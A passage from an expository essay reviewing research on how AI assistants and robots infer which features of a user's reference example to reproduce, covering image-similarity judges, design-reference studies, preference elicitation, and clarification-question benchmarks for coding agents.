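Even so, the voters often disagreed. Wang and colleagues reported human agreement of 67.5%, compared with 33.3% for random choice. They computed it as *y*₁² + *y*₂² + *y*₃², where each *y* is one picture's share of the votes. But this formula also pairs each person's vote with itself, which inflates agreement. If five people split four to one, the formula gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but only six of the ten pairs of different people agree, or 60%. Correcting for this lowers the overall figure to about 59%.

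| Judge | Agreement with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|
| LPIPS, an older measure of overall similarity | 46.2% |
| DreamSim, a newer one | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the aspect | 58.4% |
| The researchers' own model, trained on the judgments | 64.7% |

The researchers describe a considerable gap between Gemini and people, but on the corrected figure, Gemini agrees with a person about as often as another person does. There was still room for improvement, because a model can exceed 59% by predicting the most popular answer, as the researchers' own model apparently does.

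LPIPS and DreamSim give a single similarity score for all aspects, so they can't distinguish a picture that copied the palette from one that copied the pose. The trained model can, but it has leakage too. When it was used to compare pictures only by the number of objects, it rated pictures of two ducks as more similar to a reference picture of two ducks than pictures of two other things were. This would bias a check of whether a generator had copied the number without copying the ducks.

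Disagreement between people also limits how precisely anyone can score these systems. If two people can't agree on which of three pictures differs most in lighting, a user and an assistant may disagree about whether the lighting matches the reference, even when both know the user wants the lighting reproduced.

### An agent that tries to infer what to borrow

*Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clinic owner's problem. Grading means adjusting a photograph's colours and tones. A user gives the paper's agent, JarvisAura, a photograph, a reference and an instruction. The agent infers what the user wants from the reference, writes this out, and then chooses settings for the photo editor Adobe Lightroom.

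Lightroom settings can leak colours and tones from the reference into a photograph, but they can't add objects. A user may want the reference's warm palette, for example, without its strong contrast. One published instruction reads "Make my photo's colors and contrast sharp like the reference image". The agent concluded that the user wanted more than contrast, and planned a deep blue sky, very dark shadows and vivid colours throughout. That is a guess about *F*, and the example doesn't show whether the user agreed with it.

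The training offered few opportunities to learn this skill. For about 50,000 examples, the researchers applied the same settings to two photographs, then used one result as the reference and the other as the desired output. Copying every setting from the reference was therefore always correct. A language model wrote the instructions and was told to name at least one specific trait of the reference and avoid a generic request to copy it. A model also wrote the reasoning that the agent learned from, but it was given the finished edit, so the reasoning justifies a known answer.

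About 2,000 further examples came from real users of a free grading service, who picked a reference and described what they wanted. Experts made the edits, and Lin and colleagues kept an edit only if all 20 reviewers approved it. To imitate vaguer users, they also had Gemini write new instructions from the pictures alone. Adding these raised the agent's overall score, which Gemini also assigned, from 6.96 to 7.19 out of ten.

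The test used 300 more real requests, with different users, references and expert editors. Thirty people judged by majority vote whether each output succeeded.

| System | Reads the instruction | Colour difference from the expert's edit | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| JarvisAura | Yes | 10.09 | 74% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | Yes | 11.67 | 65% |
| Seedream-5-pro | Yes | 12.37 | 58% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | Yes | 13.90 | 55% |
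| ModFlows | No | 11.16 | Not rated |

JarvisAura's lead may not come from better inference. The judges also considered picture quality and whether the original content survived, and an agent that only moves sliders has an advantage on those criteria over generators that redraw the photograph. When JarvisAura and GPT-Image-2.5 both succeeded, the judges preferred JarvisAura only slightly more often.

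ModFlows transfers the reference's colours without using the instruction, yet it came closer to the experts' colours than any of the generators that did use it. Redrawing the image may have made the generators less accurate. Another likely reason is that copying the reference's whole colour scheme was nearly the right answer for many of these requests. If so, the test required little selection among the reference's features.

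Lin and colleagues also don't report separate results for vague and specific instructions. One request they show from the test is to make the sky "a more vivid turquoise blue" like the reference's, which names both the feature and where to apply it. The 30 judges were not the people who had made the requests, so if a request had said only "make mine like this", the judges too would have had to guess what the user wanted.

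## Studies of how designers use references and what AI companies instruct

The judges in the photo-grading test had to guess what other people wanted from their references. Design researchers have directly asked people what they wanted from the references they chose, sometimes during the work itself.

### What a reference is for

Professionals often collect each reference for a particular purpose. For Wang, Lu and Ponsa Campanyà (2025), in *AIdeation*, 12 designers who invent environments for games and films talked through past projects and the pictures they had gathered for them. The references fell into three groups:

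- A *hero reference* comes close to what the designer hopes to make and guides the overall mood, shapes and composition.
- A *detailed supporting reference*, typically a photograph, shows how something is built, such as a machine or a roof.
- A *miscellaneous reference* supplies something narrower, such as lighting, palette, art style or camera angle.

You can't tell from a picture alone which group it belongs to. A designer could use a photograph of a temple as a reference for a whole scene, the joints of one roof or the light at dusk. One designer used AI-generated images only for their mood, because the details in them were "often a complete mess". An assistant that copied those details would reproduce the part of the image this designer ignored.

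This matters most when a user sends several references. The poster calculation was based on the assumption that the user wanted the same features from each one, which isn't true of a concept designer's folder. If the folder contains a painting for mood, a photograph of a boiler and a sunset, the features that all three share will barely help to infer the scene the designer wants.

People outside the profession choose references in both ways. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 crowd workers to imagine commissioning a birthday invitation, upload three pictures and explain how the designer should use each one. Some people sent three invitations they liked. Others repeated one idea, such as balloons, in all three pictures, or put a sample of lettering among photographs. Their explanations ranged from the single word "colors" to full paragraphs, and the features they named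 were sometimes ambiguous. Some people used "brightness" to mean how vivid the colours were, and others used it to mean how light they were.

A reference can also stand for something that comparing surface features would not reveal. In *Towards Decoding Design Intent*, Luz, Grandi and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten creative practitioners, each about something they had made. A screenwriter explained the feeling of a script by naming 1980s action films. An architect took curves from pictures of aircraft for both structural and visual reasons. A magazine designer recorded other people's animated lettering to learn the technique behind it, so the designer's finished work might not resemble the recordings at all.

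The paper appeared in November 2026, but the interviews took place in autumn 2022, so they describe work from before generative AI was common. They also depend on what people remembered and chose to present. The screenwriter admitted that he wouldn't have talked about a project that embarrassed him.

### What designers reuse unchanged

In *IdeaBlocks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) recorded the intentions of seven people with design experience as they spent 40 minutes exploring mascot ideas with image generators. Whenever participants used a generator, a pop-up asked what they intended. Once the results appeared, it asked whether they matched the intention and, if not, why. This produced 158 records, each containing an intention, an action and the participant's judgment of whether the results matched, which is the kind of evidence the experiments on children lacked. However, Choi and colleagues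 used the records to look for themes and don't report how often the results matched.

Participants in the study rarely had a fixed picture in mind. Their intentions had three parts: a *property* to explore, such as the mascot's species; a *direction*, such as "a cat"; and a *range*, meaning how much the results could differ from an ordinary cat. Participants had no reliable way to control the range. One asked for a drawing of a soft cloud and liked the variety of drawing styles in the results. She then added "soft drawing style" to a prompt for a boy emerging from a cloud, and got a set of similar pencil drawings.

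She had wanted to reuse the variety among the pictures in the batch. The set *F* can't represent this, because it lists features of a single reference.

Choi and colleagues then built a tool with a slider for range. Twelve designers rated it 5.83 out of 7 for helping them express range, compared with 3.67 for a tool that took ordinary text prompts. Their ratings of the two tools for expressing direction did not differ significantly, probably because a text prompt conveys direction fairly well.

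Six designers later used the tool for three days. When they reused an earlier choice in a new project, they could paste it unchanged or have the system adapt it. They pasted visual properties such as style and palette unchanged 35 times out of 44, compared with 18 times out of 35 for subject matter such as characters and poses. One designer compared saved styles to colour swatches that can go into any project.

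For the bakery's page, this pattern would mean keeping the exact green and replacing the loaves. But these six people were mostly reusing their own choices, which already reflected their taste, while the clinic owner is borrowing from a stranger. Familiarity also mattered, since a designer who regularly made video thumbnails was happy to reuse backgrounds unchanged. Some people may have pasted a style unchanged because they disliked the system's adaptation of it.

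### ToMigo's editable guess

The ToMigo system writes down its guess at *F* and lets the user correct it. Hegemann and colleagues built its list of features by analysing 50 sets of pictures and explanations from the birthday survey. By the end, new sets were no longer adding new kinds of feature, and the list had ten kinds in four groups. The right-hand column below applies them to the bakery's page.

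| Group | Kind of feature | On the bakery's page |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Impression | Friendly |
| | Function | Gets visitors to book a tasting |
| Concept | Art style | Plain and homely |
| | Narrative | The neighbourhood shop |
| Content | Motifs | Loaves and cakes |
| | Composition | One column under a large photograph |
| | Words | Short sentences addressed to "you" |
| Style | Colours | Cream and dark green |
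| | Typography | A rounded serif |
| | Textures | Bread crust |

The list suits invitations and posters better than web pages. It has no obvious category for a button that stays in view, and Hegemann and colleagues say that interactive designs may need more categories.

ToMigo works in four steps:

1. A model that reads text and images describes each reference as a small graph. Each node is a design decision, such as "bold outlines", and each link gives a reason why one decision supports another.
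2. The model combines these graphs with the user's brief. It has to include everything the brief mentions and at least one feature from every image. It picks features that recur across images or stand out in one of them, and quotes its evidence for each.
3. The user can edit, delete or lock nodes, or send a message. The model then looks for conflicts elsewhere in the graph. A change from a comic style to a photographic one, for example, would probably affect the colours and textures.
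4. An image generator makes the design from the visual nodes and the references.

In one example, a user wanted a cartoon-style cover for a book of magic tricks and supplied five images. Conjuring props and sparkles appeared in several of them, so ToMigo listed both as secondary motifs.

The links may be as useful as the nodes, because they record the reasons that inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer, in a form the user can read and correct.

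Choosing features because they recur is risky, since repetition is strong evidence only when the feature is unusual among the pictures that the user might have found. Suppose someone wants a cartoon magician and finds three suitable pictures, all with top hats. If 80% of cartoon magicians wear a top hat, a user who doesn't care about hats would still get three of them about half the time (0.8³), so seeing them only doubles the odds that the user wants a hat. If 20% wear one, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and the odds rise by a factor of 125.

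### Two studies of ToMigo

In the first study, 120 people developed three design ideas each. For every idea, they wrote a short brief, found four to six images online and listed at least four key features the design should have. Hegemann and colleagues did not show the system this list. Each person then rated two pictures, one made with the graph and one without it, before rating the contents of the graph. The analysis covered 280 ideas.

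| What people rated | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The graph as a whole | 4.22 |
| How well the graph covered their key features | 4.03 |
| How well each node fitted their idea | 4.35 |
| The picture made with the graph | 3.98 |
| The picture made without it | 4.02 |

The graph captured most of what people had asked for, but it didn't improve the first picture. The two pictures were statistically equivalent. The benefit of writing out *F* therefore has to come from letting the user correct it.

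The 4.03 is the most convincing figure, because people had listed their key features before they saw any output. The 4.35 is weaker evidence, because a person who had never thought about lettering could readily agree that bold letters suit a magician, especially after seeing a picture that had them. Nobody listed features to leave out, so the study measures under-copying better than over-copying.

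In the second study, 31 people each brought their own design idea and at least four images to a lab, and worked for up to 15 minutes. Some used ToMigo, and the others an ordinary chat assistant in a similar interface. ToMigo's users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to get the best possible design (3.88 against 3.07 out of 5). Answers to the questions about giving instructions and forming intentions did not differ significantly between the groups, so the claim that people communicated their intent better relies on interviews.

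In those interviews, one user compared the list of design decisions to a sticky note for confirming what the AI had understood. Two others found the number of entries overwhelming, and another said it was easier to tell the chat what to change than to read them all within the time limit. A complete list of inferred features can take so much effort to read that people go back to describing what they want.

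### Whether users know what they want

Hegemann and colleagues compared the key features from the first study with the briefs. People had stated 49% of the features outright and implied another 35%. The remaining 16% were contradictory, unrelated to the brief or only weakly implied by it. The researchers take this as a sign that intentions evolve during design.

At least part of the 16% has a simpler explanation. People wrote their key features after choosing images but before seeing any generated design, and the comparison used only the briefs. Someone who uploaded four pictures with gold lettering may have felt no need to mention gold in the brief. These figures show that briefs leave things out, but not that people change their minds when they see results.

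The interviews in the second study are better evidence that some people do. One user of the ordinary chat assistant had wanted a bar on a beach, but thought it looked unrealistic after seeing the picture and accepted the system's version instead. The user later described the aim of the design as a relaxing atmosphere. A ToMigo user started with a clear idea of the poster and worked out only the details with the system. Another might never have considered art style if the list had not included it.

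Some of the practitioners whom Luz and colleagues interviewed described their intent as the one thing that stayed constant through a project, but by intent they meant the central idea. One of them, a screenwriter, said that everything around that idea had changed.

So people often begin with a purpose and a few firm requirements, and decide the rest as they work. The clinic owner may know that patients must be able to book quickly, but she may have no opinion about the typeface until she sees one she dislikes.

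If the user already knows which features they want, the assistant should ask before it starts. If they don't know yet, they may make up an answer to a question about typefaces, and the assistant will learn more from their reaction to a draft. In a 40-page job, the assistant should show one finished page before making the other 39. It should also let later reactions override earlier ones, since a user who approved green in the abstract but dislikes it on the page has given better evidence with the second reaction.

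Drafts influence people's preferences as well as informing them. The user with the beach bar came to prefer something the system had suggested. That may have been an improvement, but someone who sees only one draft can mistake its accidental features for decisions. Two drafts in different colours would show that the colour is still undecided.

### Ways to point at a feature

Some tools let people show which part of a reference they mean. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, gave seven professional designers a tablet and asked them to mark up images or type instructions for changing them. The designers often used arrows, circles and short notes to transfer a feature, such as fabric, from one object to another. They preferred typing both when they had a clear picture in mind and when they wanted the AI to contribute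 ideas, so a typed request can come from someone with firm intentions or from someone with hardly any.

Designers may also need different controls at different stages. *GenTune* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that ten designers and design students first adjusted the overall structure of a generated image and then its details. With the GenTune tool, a designer can select the cars in a street scene, ask for an old electric tram instead, and attach a picture of the tram. The selection limits what the reference is for, so if the picture also shows a rainy street, the designer has already indicated that the rain doesn't matter.

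ControlNet, an extension for image generators, lets people guide a new picture with only the edges, depth or poses from another. These controls specify part of *F* precisely, but they make the tool less convenient to use. A designer in the GenTune interviews objected to ComfyUI, a program that offers such controls, saying "I'm an artist, not an engineer". Park and colleagues observe that commercial platforms still rely mainly on text, with visual input mostly limited to uploading references and masking areas to change.

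Users can instead describe the role of each reference in words, as Create asks its customers to do. Even a perfect description of what the user wants doesn't guarantee that the generator will follow it. Some generators that were clearly told to take only the palette from a painting also copied its cat.

Developers who supply several examples can instead vary the features that don't matter, in line with Anthropic's prompting guide.

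### What companies tell their models

AI companies also publish instructions for the models themselves, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need to understand people's intentions, not just interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment where the instructions don't cover something. A request like "Make mine like this" specifies very little, so a model has to rely mostly on that judgment.

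The revision makes "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of the document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. For the clinic's assistant, this could mean remembering that the owner rejected a blue leaflet last month. Under the revised document, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms, which supports using a clinic's ordinary booking rules instead of the bakery's.

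Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. In a page introducing it, Anthropic argues that models should apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic concedes that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few rules for high-stakes cases.

Requests to copy an example involve the same trade-off. Lindo's fixed choice of features is a rule that customers can learn and plan around, even if it suits the dentist with the blue sign badly. An assistant that used judgment might notice the sign and keep the page blue, but it might also guess wrong, and the dentist would find its mistakes harder to predict.

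These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says in its preface that the model's behaviour may fall short of its ideals. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI does have a set of evaluations to test how closely its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented them in March, seven months before the revision.

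The worked examples in such a document could help more than its principles, because they show a model how to weigh one reading against another. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that in many of the new examples several considerations already point to the same answer, so they help little with difficult cases. The clinic owner's request is a difficult case because an assistant can accept that it should serve her intent and still not know whether she wants the green.

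How often assistants face this problem is unknown, because no public usage data appear to count "make it like this" requests. The design studies don't provide an estimate either. Hegemann and colleagues told their survey participants to upload three pictures and explain each one, whereas the clinic owner sent one page and four words.

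## Experiments on asking the user

An assistant that can't infer *F* from the example can ask the user. Researchers have tested this mainly with robots and coding agents, whose mistakes are easier to score than a user's disappointment with a web page.

### Not caring or not paying attention

In the main example of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026), a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding the arm through the movement several times. She keeps the cup upright every time, but it passes a laptop at varying distances. The recordings look the same whether she doesn't care about the laptop or does care but was too busy with the cup to think about it.

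Models of noisily rational people usually have one number for how carefully a person acts. Merker and colleagues use a separate number for each feature. Let φᵢ(τ) be the value of feature *i* added up over a movement τ, θᵢ how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ how much attention she pays to it while demonstrating. The probability that she demonstrates τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Caring and attention appear only as a product. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ predicts the same movements, so further demonstrations of the same kind reveal nothing about whether she cares. Armstrong and Mindermann's two clinic owners, one fond of misspellings and one blind to them, pose the same problem. But the robot can change βᵢ by drawing the person's attention to the feature:

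1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with the variances from simulated demonstrators, some of whom were controlling that feature and some of whom were ignoring it.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances.
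5. It names those features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations.
6. It learns a reward function from all the demonstrations, relying mostly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

Suppose simulated demonstrators produce a variance as large as the real person's 5% of the time when they take the laptop into account and 50% of the time when they ignore it. Observing that variance then multiplies the odds that the real person ignored the laptop by ten.

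In simulations, targeted requests generally recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The table shows how much their new demonstrations changed the robot's performance, on a scale where the best and worst available movements differ by 1.

| What the robot did before requesting demonstrations | Change in reward |
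|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 |
| Named the doubtful feature | +0.021 |

The gain depended on the last step of the method. When the researchers gave old and new demonstrations equal weight, the figure for the named feature fell to −0.017, about the same as for the other conditions. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did affect what people demonstrated, but it seems to have helped mainly by telling the robot what the new demonstrations were about. Similarly, an assistant that asks the clinic owner for a page whose colours she likes could look at that page's colours and ignore its typeface.

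Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload participants reported. Five participants preferred this approach, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching said it was easier to correct a movement they had seen.

The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it names the wrong one. They also told participants at the start that all four goals mattered, including avoiding the laptop, so nobody was indifferent. The study therefore tested whether people can supply a neglected feature, not whether the robot can distinguish neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

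For the clinic owner, that first question might be enough. The rest of the method doesn't fit her request well, because variance can't be measured from a single page. The language model's filter would also tend to remove personal tastes, since few people would call green necessary for a clinic's website.

### Showing a change and asking whether it matters

Merker's robot relies on people understanding the name of a feature, while Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) show people the feature itself in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. In their example, a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused it.

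The owner demonstrates the task once. A program then looks for the smallest edit to the scene that would have made the robot behave as the owner did. If *aₜ* is the robot's action at moment *t* in the edited scene and *hₜ* is the owner's action, the program minimises the number of changed features, subject to

|*aₜ* − *hₜ*| < ε at every moment *t*.

Here the smallest edit is to make the mug ceramic. The owner watches the robot succeed with a ceramic mug, and the program prompts her to say whether the material should matter. If she says no, the program makes copies of her demonstration with mugs of every known material and retrains the robot on them. If she says yes, perhaps because she considers the glass object a cup and not a mug, the program doesn't teach the robot to ignore the material.

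This divides the work sensibly. The owner can't see which feature the robot was relying on, so the program finds out, and the owner decides whether the robot should rely on it.

In a pilot study with five people and no edited scenes, nobody identified the relevant features more accurately than chance. In the main experiment, 20 people gave a total of 240 responses on three simulated tasks. Seeing the edited scene made them significantly more accurate on all three, and the gain was largest on the task with the most possible shapes and colours.

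Participants also had to reject changes that did matter, such as an edited scene containing a red object when the goal was to reach a blue one. They did so 79% of the time. Accepting such a change would teach the robot to ignore something the user cares about. Peng and colleagues gave participants their goals in writing, so the 79% doesn't show how well people judge changes against preferences they have never put into words.

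The clinic's assistant could change only a draft's palette and ask the owner whether the page still resembles the bakery's in the way she meant. She could answer without knowing the word "palette".

### Questions, examples and written descriptions

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn people's preferences by asking about them. They ran the test with GPT-4 and 388 participants, each of whom considered one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which e-mail addresses a website should accept.

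Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method. The model asked some participants yes-or-no questions and others open questions. For a third group, it invented cases to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help. For the articles, additional groups judged examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and the model predicted their answers. The main score measured how much the method raised the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer, with more credit for information that arrived early.

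Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread. Open questions did significantly better than existing examples for the articles. Participants generally found the interactive methods no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

On the e-mail task, the model predicted people's answers slightly less well with their written descriptions than with no information, although this could be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The invented cases were the only interactive method that produced a significant improvement on this task, perhaps because people can judge a case even when they can't state their own rule accurately.

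Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model changed people's preferences. They compared these participants' later judgments with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no such effect. This is reassuring about short conversations, but a finished draft shows the user much more than a question does, and some people in the ToMigo study changed their minds after seeing a draft.

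### Coding agents and hidden requirements

Researchers can test this more strictly with software, because they can write down everything a client wants, hide some of it from the agent, and run the finished program to see what is missing.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) did this with 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o made three vague versions of each problem by removing the goal, removing a condition or replacing a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". A script played the user. If the original problem required a list in descending order, for example, the script gave that answer when the agent asked about order.

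GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when it had the missing information and 9% when it had only the vague versions. Ordinary vagueness probably causes fewer failures, because human reviewers had checked that nobody could solve these vague versions without making assumptions. On the bakery's page, many guesses would be right or harmless.

The agents differed in how much of the missing information they recovered and how quickly.

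| Agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.58 |

The last column counts only the conditions that an agent recovered, so an agent that asks one good question and gives up looks fast. *ClarEval* therefore also has a combined score, which gives 1/log₂(turn + 1) points for each condition recovered and none for the rest. A condition recovered in the first turn is worth 1 point, and one recovered in the third turn is worth half a point.

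These models are about a year old, but the way they asked questions is still instructive. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sorting order. A busy clinic owner would probably prefer three questions in one message to three messages spread over a morning.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The hidden requirements come from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. A language model plays the client and answers the agent's questions, and another model checks each reply before the agent sees it. An agent completes a task only if its software passes every test.

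The researchers tried two of the cheaper models under four conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions allowed throughout | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking before coding closed more than half of the gap between having no answers and having the full requirements. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from questions the agents never asked. Across the nine models tested, agents typically stopped asking after learning the full details of between a third and just over half of the hidden requirements. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, as agents later misdescribed only 3% to 6% of the requirements that a client had fully explained. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks.

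Agents did worse when they could keep asking during the work, which is surprising because they were also free to ask everything at the start. The researchers suspect that agents confused their old assumptions with the client's new answers. Agents that could start coding immediately may also have asked fewer questions. Either way, an assistant building forty pages for the clinic should settle the tone before writing the first one, though it can't expect to settle everything by then. In the real Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and clients mentioned the rest later.

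### Building first and correcting afterwards

An assistant can also let the user react to a draft instead of asking questions. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 web projects. A coding agent receives a short request, such as one for a shopping site with a product list and a cart, and builds the site without asking anything. Another agent tries out the site in a browser, a language model turns the failures into user feedback, and the coding agent revises the site. The table shows the percentage of tests passed, weighted by difficulty.

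| Model | Full requirements, one attempt | Short request, first attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8 | 41.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

By the third attempt, every model scored higher than it had with the full requirements. But the agents with the full requirements had only one attempt, and feedback also helps fix ordinary bugs unrelated to what the user wanted, so this doesn't mean that a vague request with feedback is better than a complete one. A fairer comparison would give both groups three attempts.

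The simulated user is also unusually diligent, working through a long list of tests after every draft. Even with this help, the best model completed only 52% of the projects in three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all of them within eight.

Less feedback sometimes worked better. When a basic feature failed, the testing agent did not test or comment on the features that depended on it. With this approach, the share of failures that agents repaired rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Similarly, the clinic owner might get a better second draft by saying that the whole page sounds too stiff than by marking thirty sentences.

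The simulated users in both studies know all the requirements from the start, but real clients sometimes don't. *SWE-Clar* may therefore overstate how much an assistant can learn from questions alone.

Conversation can also make the result worse. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4o looked at a picture of a chart and described the desired result to another copy, which had to write the code without seeing the picture. The code was correct 68.4% of the time without any conversation, 75.2% after a conversation in a cooperative style, and 64.6% after one in a style called "inquisitive". In the inquisitive style, the coding model was instructed to work out what the user was implicitly asking and answer that. The drop is therefore more likely to come from the model becoming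 more committed to a wrong guess than from it asking too many questions.

### Four ways to settle a doubtful feature

Suppose the clinic's assistant has decided that it needs to know more about the green. It could try any of the following.

| Method | What the owner receives | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the feature | "Do you want the same green?" | She already has an opinion | She may make up an answer |
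| Show variants | The same page in green and in blue | She can judge the colour but not describe it | Each feature needs its own comparison |
| State an assumption and proceed | A finished page and the note "I kept the green" | A mistake is easy to correct | She may not read the note |
| Request another reference | "Could you send another page you like?" | The assistant has no good guesses of its own | She may like the two pages for different reasons |

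None of the experiments above compared all four on the same requests, so choosing between them takes some judgment.

Asking the owner directly takes the least effort if she knows the answer. The assistant can only ask about features it has thought of, but she can answer a yes-or-no question about the green in seconds, and a misunderstanding about it could spoil every page of the site.

An assistant can make variants faster than a person can judge them. Checking all twelve features of the bakery's page one at a time would take twelve comparisons, and showing every combination would take 2¹² = 4,096 drafts. Changing several features at once doesn't solve this, because if one draft is green with a serif typeface and the other is blue without serifs, the assistant can't tell from her choice whether the colour or the typeface decided it. Variants are therefore most useful for one or two matters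 of taste, such as palette and tone, which are hard to put into words.

When an assistant states an assumption, the wording determines whether the user can catch a mistake. *RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) studied a small version of this problem, in which somebody asks what colour "the bus" is in a picture with several buses. A careful reply asks which bus they mean or describes each one. "The bus in the middle is blue" assumes they mean a particular bus but lets them notice a misunderstanding, whereas "The bus is red" does not. On a sample of 25 pictures, people gave a careful reply 91% of the time. The best model, a version of GPT-4o, did so for 43% of the full set, and none of the models asked which bus the person meant unless the researchers prompted them to.

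The same applies to a web page. If the assistant says "I made the text more formal than the bakery's," the owner knows which feature it dropped and can object, whereas "I used a professional tone" sounds fine to almost anyone.

A second reference can reveal features that the assistant had not considered, and it rules out many incidental ones. The bakery's page has seven incidental features. If each has a one in four chance of appearing on the second page, an average of fewer than two will appear on both pages. But the owner may struggle to find a page with all five of her intended features. If each appears independently on half of all pages, only one page in 32 has all of them. If she sends a page with four, an assistant that keeps only what the two pages share will drop the fifth.

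A more specific request avoids much of this. If the assistant asks the owner for a page whose colours she likes, she needs to match only one feature, and the assistant knows how to interpret what she sends. This combines a named feature with a new example, as Merker's robot did, and might suit an owner who can recognise colours she likes but has trouble describing them.

### What questions cost the user

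One objection to asking the user so much is that the clinic owner wrote only four words to save time. If she has to answer a dozen questions, she might as well have written proper instructions.

The experiments don't suggest that a few questions feel like a burden. Li and colleagues' participants found answering questions no harder than writing a description, and naming a feature didn't add to the workload of Merker's participants. But researchers were paying many of these participants, and none had anything else to do. The coding benchmarks don't show whether questions are a burden either. *SWE-Clar* reports that the agents cost about $0.10 to $11 per task to run, but it leaves out the cost of a client's time.

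*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on one person's limited attention. An agent can search for missing information itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and it can do other work while it waits for an answer. The clinic's assistant could look for the phone number on the clinic's old website and ask only about the green, which it can't look up.

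Some researchers include the cost of questions in their scores. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist people through a series of steps, uses

*U* = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A robot that helps correctly in 60% of steps without asking scores 0.60. If it asks a question in half of the steps and its accuracy rises to 85%, its score falls to about 0.57. The formula is easy to calculate, but it penalizes a question about rounded corners as much as one about same-day appointments, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad. The rule from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suits the clinic better because it compares the penalty for each question with the improvement the answer would bring, and users can set the penalty themselves.

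Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before making its recommendations. Each person received three sets of recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

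People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, requested fewer changes, and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, follow their answer, and still miss the one-week deadline for installation.

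The questions also led to recommendations that better suited people's preferences, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the two effects separately. Some participants may have checked less because the recommendations were better, despite their faults, and not because the questions had reassured them.

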